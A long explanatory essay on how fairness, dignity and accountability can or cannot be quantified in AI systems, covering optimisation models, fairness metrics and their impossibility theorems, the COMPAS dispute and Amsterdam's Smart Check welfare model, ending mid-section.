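# Which ethical dimensions of AI resist quantification: fairness, dignity and accountability in organisations and in mathematical models

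## How does an ethical aim become part of a mathematical model?

Quantifying something means representing it with numbers, so that people can count, compare and calculate with it. In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), this covers most attempts to build a moral aim into a system, such as a formula that compares how a lender treats men and women, or a limit on how often a fraud detector may wrongly flag an innocent person. Companies and public bodies that use AI commonly promise fairness, respect for human dignity and accountability. Fairness concerns how an organisation treats people relative to one another, and how it reaches its decisions about them. Dignity is the worth that every person has simply as a person. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The AI systems these organisations use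 work by computing numbers, usually by making one number as large or as small as possible. People disagree about how much of each promise can be expressed in this form.

### A small optimisation model

Suppose a firm has 100 applicants for a job and time to interview 20 of them. Software has given each applicant a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how well they would do the work. An optimisation model describes a choice like this mathematically. It specifies the options, which here are the groups of applicants the firm might invite. It also has an objective function, the number the firm tries to maximise or minimise, which here is the sum of the invited applicants' scores. Finally, it has constraints, which are conditions an option must meet however well it does on the objective. The only constraint here is that the firm can invite at most 20 people. If xᵢ is 1 when the firm invites applicant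 i and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is that applicant's score, the firm maximises s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ ≤ 20.

The solution is to take the 20 highest scores. Suppose that 60 of the applicants are men and 40 are women, and the top 20 consists of 16 men and 4 women. About 27% of the men and 10% of the women get an interview, a gap of nearly 17 percentage points. The model does not include this gap, so nothing in the calculation will reduce it.

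The same difficulty arises in many areas of operational research, the discipline that applies such models to practical decisions. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023) give several examples in *Operational Research*. If a health service allocates donated organs in the most economically efficient way, patients with certain conditions may wait far longer than others. If engineers time traffic lights to get the most cars through a junction, drivers on a side street may never get a green light.

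### Three ways to put the aim in

Suppose the firm decides that men and women should have about the same chance of an interview. Starting from the top 20, it can drop a man and invite a woman instead. Each swap narrows the gap by about 4 percentage points and lowers the total score by more than the last: 1 point, then 2, then 4, then 7. After four swaps, the firm invites 12 men and 8 women, which is one in five of each group. The number of swaps the model makes depends on how the firm writes the aim down.

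One way is to add a weighted term to the objective, so that the firm maximises the total score minus a weight times the gap. If each percentage point of gap counts as half a score point, the reduction in the gap from each swap is worth slightly more than 2 points, so the first two swaps raise the objective and the third does not. With a weight of 2, all four swaps raise it. The weight sets how much predicted quality the firm will give up for more equality between the sexes, and somebody has to choose it. Petropoulos and colleagues note that justifying this choice is a general problem with the method, particularly when the two quantities are measured in different units. The same method can be used in machine learning, where a computer adjusts a model to reduce its errors on past data. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) propose taking the usual measure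 of error and subtracting a weight times social welfare, a single number for how good a distribution of benefits is. Training then searches for a model that keeps this combined measure low.

A second way is to keep the objective unchanged and add a constraint with a tolerance, here that the gap may not exceed 5 percentage points. The model now makes three swaps and stops, and it would make the same three even if they worsened the objective value ten times as much. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, this is the typical form in machine learning, where designers minimise losses while bounding some measure of disparity between groups. The tolerance is often a rule of thumb. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes one that requires the selection rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. In our example, selecting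 thirteen men and seven women would just meet this requirement.

Constraints are also not always strictly enforced. *Is diverse and inclusive AI trapped in the gap* (Geldhauser and Diebel-Fischer, 2024) discusses a method for search engines that caps how many of the top results may share a sensitive attribute. The method's designers argued that a cap enforces diversity more effectively than a diversity term in the objective. But finding the best ranking under such caps is computationally very hard in general, and so is checking whether any ranking satisfies them all. The fast version of the method therefore meets the caps only approximately and sometimes exceeds them.

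The firm could instead rank its aims by priority. If it first makes the gap as small as possible, and then chooses the highest-scoring selection among those that achieve this, it selects 12 men and 8 women, however much this lowers the total score. If it puts the total score first, the gap only decides between selections with equal scores, and the firm again selects 16 men and 4 women.

| How the aim enters the model | Men and women invited | Gap in interview rates | Total score given up |
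|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16 and 4 | 16.7 points | 0 |
| Weight of 0.5 per point of gap | 14 and 6 | 8.3 points | 3 |
| Constraint: gap of at most 5 points | 13 and 7 | 4.2 points | 7 |
| Priority: smallest gap first | 12 and 8 | 0 | 14 |

A model can rank people as well as aims in order of priority. *Leximin*, also called leximax, first makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) compare this with maximising total utility, where utility is a number for how well off someone is. In their two-person example, maximising the total gives 101 to one person and nothing to the other, while leximin gives each of them 50. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) combines the two approaches in a procedure that settles the smaller utilities earlier in a sequence of calculations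 but counts total utility at every step.

### Classifiers and their errors

In the example, the scores were given. In practice they often come from a binary classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as people who would do a job well and people who would not. The classifier usually computes a score for each case and labels cases above a threshold as positives, or "flagged", and the rest as negatives.

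A confusion matrix counts how often the sorting is right and wrong. Suppose 30 of the 100 applicants would do the job well. That share, 30%, is the base rate. Suppose also that the firm sets its threshold to flag 20 people.

| | Would do the job well (30) | Would not (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for interview (20) | 15 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Not flagged (80) | 15 false negatives | 65 true negatives |

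The five false positives can look like a small problem or a fairly large one. The classifier wrongly flags 5 of the 70 people who would not do well, which is a false positive rate of about 7%. But of the 20 people it flags, it flags 5 wrongly, which is a false discovery rate of 25%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the firm flags 40 people instead of 20, it might find 24 of the 30 good applicants and turn away only 6, but 16 of its interviews would go to people who would not do well. Which mistake is worse depends on the setting. In hiring, a false negative means a good applicant loses the chance of a job. In lending, where a positive is a loan the bank expects the borrower to repay, a false positive can be worse. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, cite simulations in which lenders equalised approval rates between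 groups by lending to people who then defaulted. In a substantial number of runs, the disadvantaged group ended up worse off.

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a system treats groups or individuals. Many common ones compare two confusion matrices, one for each group. A firm might compare interview rates, false positive rates or false discovery rates, but in nearly all realistic cases it cannot equalise all three at once.

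### Proxies

The table above assumes that somebody knows who would do the job well. No firm knows this, least of all about the people it rejected. Firms therefore have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. For job performance, the proxy might be a supervisor's rating after one year.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) use the social science term "construct" for what a proxy stands in for, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Turning a construct into a number requires assumptions, and they argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the number. Even monthly income can be measured badly. They cite a Human Rights Watch finding that the system for Universal Credit, a British welfare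 benefit, added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose support as a result.

A better-known case comes from American healthcare, where software estimated which patients most needed extra care. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* that the software used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But the health system spends less on black patients than on white patients with the same need, so the software underestimated how sick black patients were, an error that could occur even if a model predicted cost perfectly.

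In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that choosing a proxy is already an ethical choice, though development teams often treat it as technical work. They interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems against human trafficking. Because trafficking is difficult to observe, developers look for signs of it in online advertisements. The paper cites earlier studies that found some of these signs in advertisements for consensual sex work and others in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Whoever decides what counts as a sign therefore also decides, in effect, which innocent people may come under suspicion. Fourteen interviews cannot establish how often developers overlook this, but the evidence that the signs are ambiguous comes from the earlier studies.

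The ethical aim also usually enters the model through a proxy. The firm in the example cared about treating men and women fairly, and it represented that aim in its model as a gap in interview rates. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that a lottery would satisfy a demand for equal rates, but that most people would think it a poor way to fill a job.

### From a principle to a specification

Organisations state their aims far more loosely than this. More than 40 countries have adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The five headings are inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability. In other guidelines, the most common principles are transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness, according to a review in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025).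 De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby of American chief executives, which committed companies to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, and explicitly named fairness.

An engineer cannot compute anything from such a statement. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes the missing steps as a hierarchy: a general value, then a norm that states what the value demands in a particular setting, then a design requirement. For the firm, the value might be fairness and the norm that men and women should have a similar chance of an interview. The requirement might be that in each month's applications the interview rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. A program can check only the requirement. To write it, somebody has to decide whose treatment counts, what data to keep about them, which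 rates to compare and how much inequality to tolerate. Somebody must also decide what to give up when the requirement conflicts with cost or accuracy. The word "fairness" doesn't settle these questions, and people answer them differently. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes units of a single company interpreting the same principle differently, depending on their region or sector. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that ethical frameworks have changed how organisations design AI systems.

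Researchers have nonetheless produced many measures. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 of them from 257 computing papers and sorted them under eleven ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together accounted for about 90%. The other seven principles, including dignity and responsibility, shared the remaining tenth or so. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold. The collection ended in February 2024 and excludes companies' private measures. It is good evidence of where researchers have put their effort, but a principle might have few measures either because it is impossible to measure or because it is unfashionable to study.

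### Four meanings of "resists quantification"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on managing the risks of AI, which it is now revising. In the section on measurement, *Measure*, NIST asks organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance and to document any risks or characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. That "cannot" can mean at least four things, and so can the more general claim that some part of ethics resists quantification.

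When an ethical aim resists quantification, it may mean that nobody has measured it well yet. One example is a patient's need for care when past spending is the only measure in use. People broadly agree about what they want to know, and a better proxy or better data would bring them closer to it. Jacobs and Wallach treat disagreements in such cases as disagreements about measurement. They recommend the ordinary social science tests of whether a measure gives consistent results and whether it captures what its users think it captures.

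Some ethical aims, such as privacy, can be measured only after a contested choice of values. Van de Poel finds at least three conceptions of privacy in the literature: keeping information secret, controlling who receives it, and letting it flow only where the norms of the setting allow, as when a patient tells a doctor something that an employer should not hear. The designer of a health app could turn any of the three into testable requirements. Under the first, the app should collect as little information as possible. Under the second, it should let users choose what they share and change their minds. Data about users cannot show which conception is right. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about such choices openly, as questions of values, because putting the arguments in mathematical form shuts out many of the people the system will affect. Geldhauser and Diebel-Fischer also fear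 that once a score has fixed one meaning of a word, people will stop debating the others. They support this with analogies from medical ethics and the debate over self-driving cars rather than with a case in which a score had that effect.

People can also accept a measurement but object to how it is used. An employer can count factory injuries exactly, yet someone may be appalled by a formula that accepts one more injury for every 10,000 extra units of output, because it treats injuries and output as exchangeable. Van de Poel separates design methods along this line. Some, such as cost-benefit analysis, look for the best overall result by making values commensurable, that is, comparable on one common scale. Others set a minimum for each value and look for a design that meets them all. The weight on the gap in the hiring model belongs to the first approach. Someone who rejects the exchange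 denies that any weight could be correct, however carefully the firm chose it.

Finally, the thing to be measured may be an act or a relation between people rather than a quantity. An apology, for example, is something one party does towards another. A company can count the apologies it sends, time them, and ask recipients to rate their sincerity, and these numbers may be useful evidence of whether something is going well or badly. But if it sent twice as many automatic letters of regret, it would double the count without necessarily having apologised to anyone. Neither a more precise instrument nor an agreed definition would solve this problem.

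These meanings can overlap. A hospital's formula for allocating beds might use a bad proxy for need, rest on a disputed idea of who should come first, and trade away something the hospital should not have traded. Fixing any one of these faults would not fix the others.

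## Why do fairness metrics contradict one another?

A system that does well on one fairness metric may do badly on another. The best-known example is a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The two sides had the same data and mostly agreed about the facts, but they disagreed about which numbers should be equal.

### The COMPAS dispute

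COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire about matters such as earlier arrests, work, housing and drug use. It does not ask about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records, and concluded that the software was biased against black people. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the error rates behind this charge. If scores above 4 count as high risk, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but only 23% of the white ones. It failed to flag 28% of the black defendants who did reoffend, and 48% of the white ones. (The data record arrests rather than crimes, so "reoffend" here means that police arrested the person again.)

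Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong numbers to compare and pointed out that a high score was about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova's figures imply that 62% of the black defendants with high scores reoffended, and 59% of the white ones. Other researchers found that, at each score, about the same share of black and white defendants reoffended. Raghavan (2024) observes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that none of this contradicted ProPublica's findings.

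Disputes like this are older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

### What each metric compares

Five metrics matter most here. In the table, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in a group.

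| Metric | Number that should be the same in each group | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | Groups should receive a benefit or burden at the same rate |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | People who will not reoffend should run the same risk of a false alarm |
| Equal false negative rates | FN / (FN + TP) | People who really are ill, or really would do the job well, should run the same risk of being overlooked |
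| Equal false discovery rates | FP / (FP + TP) | A flag should be equally strong evidence about anyone who receives it |
| Calibration | Among people with score s, the share who have the property, which should equal s | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it |

Instead of the fourth metric, the false discovery rate, researchers often report the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged correctly. The PPV equals 1 minus the false discovery rate. Predictive parity means that two groups have the same PPV.

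Predictive parity is close to calibration, but a system can have one without the other. Calibration is assessed at each score separately, while predictive parity is assessed across everyone above the threshold. If most of the flagged people in one group score 5 and most of those in another score 9, a flag is stronger evidence in the second group, even though any given score corresponds to the same probability in both.

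Statistical parity is the only one of the five metrics that an organisation can check without knowing people's actual outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) links this advantage to its adoption in many legal and professional frameworks. But Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that when base rates differ between groups, an algorithm that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate statistical parity. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that a designer could then get closer to parity by making predictions known to be wrong. This matters less in hiring or university admissions, where an institution may want equal selection rates for their own sake, than in predicting crime.

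The maxim "treat like cases alike" does not settle the COMPAS dispute because both sides can appeal to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes. For Northpointe, two defendants are alike if they have the same score, and they should then be equally likely to reoffend. For ProPublica, they are alike if they go on to behave the same way, and the software should then be equally likely to flag them.

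### Why equal reliability produces unequal errors

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p, so that pN of them will reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of these reoffenders whom the system misses, so the number of true positives is pN × (1 − FNR).

The PPV then fixes the number of false positives. If the PPV is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV in total. The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend. N cancels, leaving the equation in Chouldechova's 2017 revision of the paper:

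FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Consider two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. Suppose the system finds 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

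The system is equally reliable for both groups and equally good at finding reoffenders in both, but people in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely as those in group B to be wrongly flagged.

A more accurate system would not change that ratio if PPV and FNR were still the same in both groups, because the false positive rates would then differ only through p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If the system's PPV and detection rate both rose to 95%, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. Far fewer innocent people would be wrongly flagged, but those in group A would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

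The designer could equalise the false positive rates by using a stricter threshold for group A. But to bring that group's rate down to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the system would have to miss 80% of the group's reoffenders instead of 20%. The two groups would then have unequal false negative rates.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, a system with equal PPV and equal FNR would flag black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not. The actual ratio was nearly 2. The difference in base rates therefore made some disparity unavoidable if a high score was to be equally reliable for both races, but it does not account for all of the disparity that ProPublica found. Much of the rest came from the difference in FNR, since COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only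 52% of white ones.

### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who will not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

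The proof is short enough to work through with groups A and B. Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of people who will. By assumption, x and y are the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of people in it who will reoffend. For group A this gives 50x + 50y = 50, and for group B it gives 80x + 20y = 20. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who will reoffend has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions.

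Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody predicts crime, illness or job performance perfectly. An engineer can equalise the base rates in a dataset by resampling it, but they may still differ among the people the system will be applied to. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment that equalised base rates this way in hiring data. The result looked equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% appeared when the researchers used data from an audit study, which tests how employers treat comparable applicants.

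The theorem applies to any method of assigning probabilities to people, whether an algorithm or a judge's intuition. Statistical parity does not avoid the problem either. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates differ, it conflicts with calibration, and also with the two conditions on average scores taken together.

The theorem shows that three equalities cannot all hold exactly. This would make fairness impossible only if fairness required all three to hold exactly. People sometimes conclude from the theorem alone that fairness is impossible, an inference that Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, call "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorem also does not show that fairness cannot be quantified. The metrics in the COMPAS dispute were easy to calculate, but the parties had no agreed reason for choosing between them, and better measurement could not have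 supplied one.

### How close can a system come?

Many practitioners would accept nearly equal rates. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and the system again has a PPV and a detection rate of 80% in both groups. The false positive rates are then 20% and about 13%. If the PPV in the second group falls to 77%, its false positive rate rises to about 16%, and none of the three rates differs between the groups by more than 5 percentage points.

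In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) divided the possible rates into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations in which two groups had similar false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs. They found 3,640 combinations when these measures had to match exactly, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 when the measures could differ by up to 10 points. Even with a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they report that differences of 10 to 15 points are common.

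They then looked for solutions in five real datasets, with mixed results. In Ukrainian school exam data, a solution existed for the mathematics exam whatever share of pupils the system selected, because boys and girls had almost the same base rate. They found none for the German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. They also found none for the Ukrainian exam when they compared boys with girls, though those base rates differed by only 6 points.

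There are two reasons for caution about the successes. First, the search used the real outcomes to look for a group of people who would satisfy the constraints. A system that has to choose before the outcomes are known might not find such a group, even if one exists. Second, a tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative difference. If the false positive rate were 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B, the system would pass a 5-point test, but innocent people in group A would be four times as likely to be flagged. Whether the difference or the ratio matters more is itself a question about fairness.

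Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact account of the trade-off. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

imbalance between groups + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × d

Imbalance here means a difference between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. Both terms on the left are weighted sums. The last factor, d, measures how unevenly the outcomes are distributed across the groups. In the example, group A contains 50 of the 70 reoffenders (71%) but 50 of the 130 other people (38%), so d is about 0.33.

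Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". A correction that leaves the accuracy of the scores unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that makes the scores less accurate raises the total. Halving the mean squared error halves the total. Accuracy and fairness are therefore not opposed in general, although designers often have to give up some accuracy to improve a particular metric. On standard datasets, many methods for making algorithms fairer mostly exchanged one violation for another.

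The word "budget" can mislead because unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other, so two large violations can produce a small total. The weights depend on how many people have each outcome or score and how mixed the groups are among them, not on how much harm a violation does. The result also depends on the outcome being yes or no. For systems that predict a quantity, such as a person's income, Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which calibration and balance both hold, even though the groups have different averages and the predictions are imperfect.

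### Does fairness require all of these metrics?

Another response to the theorem is that fairness does not require every metric in it. Hedden argues that fairness may require calibration but requires none of the others. In a simplified version of his example, two rooms each hold 100 people, and each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, half the coins are marked 90% and half 10%. In the second, half are marked 60% and half 40%. An algorithm reads each mark and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

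About half the people in each room will get heads, so the base rates are equal. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm doesn't use information about which room a person is in. Yet it will have wrongly predicted heads for about 10% of the people who get tails in the first room and 40% in the second. If this algorithm is fair, fairness cannot require equal false positive rates. The algorithm in Hedden's own example violates all the metrics he discusses except calibration. He allows that a violation might still be evidence of unfairness.

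Corbett-Davies and Goel, whose argument Raghavan summarises, object that error rates depend too much on people who are far from the threshold. Suppose 100 more people join group B, each with a 90% chance of reoffending. The system flags all of them, and 10 turn out not to reoffend. The group's false positive rate rises from 5% to about 16%, although the system treats its existing members exactly as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather weigh the costs and benefits of each decision, which usually requires calibrated scores. But they don't think calibration is enough. Goel warns in the abstract of a talk announced as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that it "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

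Those who favour error rates as a measure of fairness tend to start from what happens to people after the prediction. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which anyone rated high risk receives a harsher penalty. If that penalty added one year in prison, the COMPAS error rates would mean that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, black defendants spent on average about 11 weeks longer in prison than white defendants, even though the scores were calibrated.

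The philosopher Deborah Hellman, whom Raghavan also discusses, argues that calibration is relevant to what we should believe about someone, whereas fairness concerns how we act. She proposes looking at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it indicates how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. For COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate among black defendants and about half the false negative rate among white defendants. It looks as if detaining an innocent person counted as a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one when the defendant was black, and as a bigger mistake when the defendant was white. Hellman treats such a difference as evidence of unfairness, not proof. In a 2025 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King take a similar view because they think fairness means caring equally about each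 group.

Some philosophers also reject Hedden's defence of calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not usually consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. Others question Hedden's coin example. Hertweck (2023) summarises *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden which mainly argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

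Part of this disagreement is about whether to assess predictions or the way people use them. Hedden's claim covers only predictions, and he says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Someone could accept his argument about the coins and still think it unfair to imprison people on the basis of the predictions, if the burden of mistakes falls mainly on one group. The choice of metric would then depend on what the prediction is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second examination, equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a score that a doctor will interpret. These are sensible defaults, but false positives can also matter in screening, for example when they lead to a painful and unnecessary biopsy.

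*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that no metric is perfect and practitioners must choose according to the setting. Amsterdam had to make such choices when it tested a model for checking welfare applications. Some critics go further and ask why the base rates differ.

### Could a longer list of metrics settle it?

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of metrics can guarantee that an algorithm treats two groups alike. Each metric compares an average in one group with an average in the other, and any finite set of averages can match while the groups still differ. For instance, men and women might have the same average income while men's incomes vary more. Comparing average incomes would show no difference, but a lender that required an income of £80,000 would approve more men. Adding approval rates to the list would reveal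 this difference, but the list will always miss another unless the two groups' data are identical. Unlike the earlier theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because the difference a list misses may not matter morally. Mathematically, any function of people's data can serve as a fairness criterion, including many that nobody would care about. Smola and Smola also show that the largest difference a list can miss shrinks as one adds the most informative criteria, so a long, well-chosen list can be useful even though it is never complete.

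The number of groups is a problem too. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups in an example that combines ethnicity, nationality, gender and three yes-or-no characteristics. Many of these subgroups would contain too few people to estimate an error rate. In a group of one, a system is either 100% or 0% accurate. More data would help with this, but it would not answer an objection that the philosopher Lily Hu raised in 2025. Hu disputes the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of her objection, a score may be calibrated for men and women, and for black and white people, but each person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them.

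### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Two other definitions avoid comparing group averages. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, give the formula. If h(i) is the system's score for person i, then for every pair of people i and j:

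distance between h(i) and h(j) ≤ λ × distance between i and j

The constant λ sets how quickly scores may change as people become less alike. The difficulty is in the last term, the distance between two people. Suppose two people apply for a loan with the same income and savings, but one spent three of the past ten years caring for a parent. A bank could treat the gap in employment as a large difference, a small one or none, and the same scores could be fair under one choice and unfair under another. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the distance as "externally defined", meaning someone has to supply it before the formula can be used.

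Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. In symbols, if A is the attribute in question, such as sex, and X is everything else the system knows about the person, then for every possible prediction y:

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

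Here Ŷ is the prediction, a is the person's actual sex and a′ is the other one. Setting A to a′ changes both the recorded sex and whatever the person's sex has caused. Working out what that includes requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what.

Suppose a hiring system gives a woman a low score because she has five years less experience than other applicants. If, in the causal model, women have less experience because they more often interrupt their careers to raise children, she would have had more experience as a man, and the system is unfair to her. If sex has no effect on experience in the model, the same system may be fair on the same data. Evidence can help us choose between these assumptions, but it cannot settle which effects of sex a prediction may reflect. The original definition of counterfactual fairness forbids all of them, which would be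 a mistake in a system that estimates the risk of breast cancer. Later versions permit some causal paths and block others, and the designer has to choose which.

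## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair model?

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Dutch authorities had a poor record with such software, having wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a national scandal over childcare benefits. Amsterdam tested its model for bias, took outside advice and gave journalists its code, but abandoned the project after a pilot in 2023. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still scarce. One case cannot show whether such models can be fair in general, but this one left enough data to distinguish several causes of failure.

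### The model

Caseworkers already checked every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations published by the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer applications and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as protecting people from debt, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

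The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's Personal Data Commission approved the project.

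The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 but did not reject them. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay the benefit.

### Which group did the first model treat unfairly?

The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports wrote its own tests of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the tests and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

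| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who does worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three metrics. On the last, it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because flags on their applications were more likely to be mistakes.

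Lighthouse Reports does not state the base rates, meaning the share of each group that needed investigating, but they can be calculated from these figures. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants, and these people were 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating. Dutch applicants who did not need investigating were therefore 13.70/25.86, or 53%, of all Dutch applicants, so the base rate was about 47%. The same calculation gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The impossibility results in the previous section imply that an imperfect model could not have equalised every metric with base rates this far apart.

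The figures in the table look as if they come from the training data, which was drawn from cases that somebody had already chosen to investigate. More than 50% of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. But the figures also imply that non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, which is close to the 30% that Lighthouse Reports gives for a later test on newer applications, so it is uncertain which dataset they come from. The table therefore does not establish that 60% of non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam submitted suspect applications.

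### The city's choice of metric

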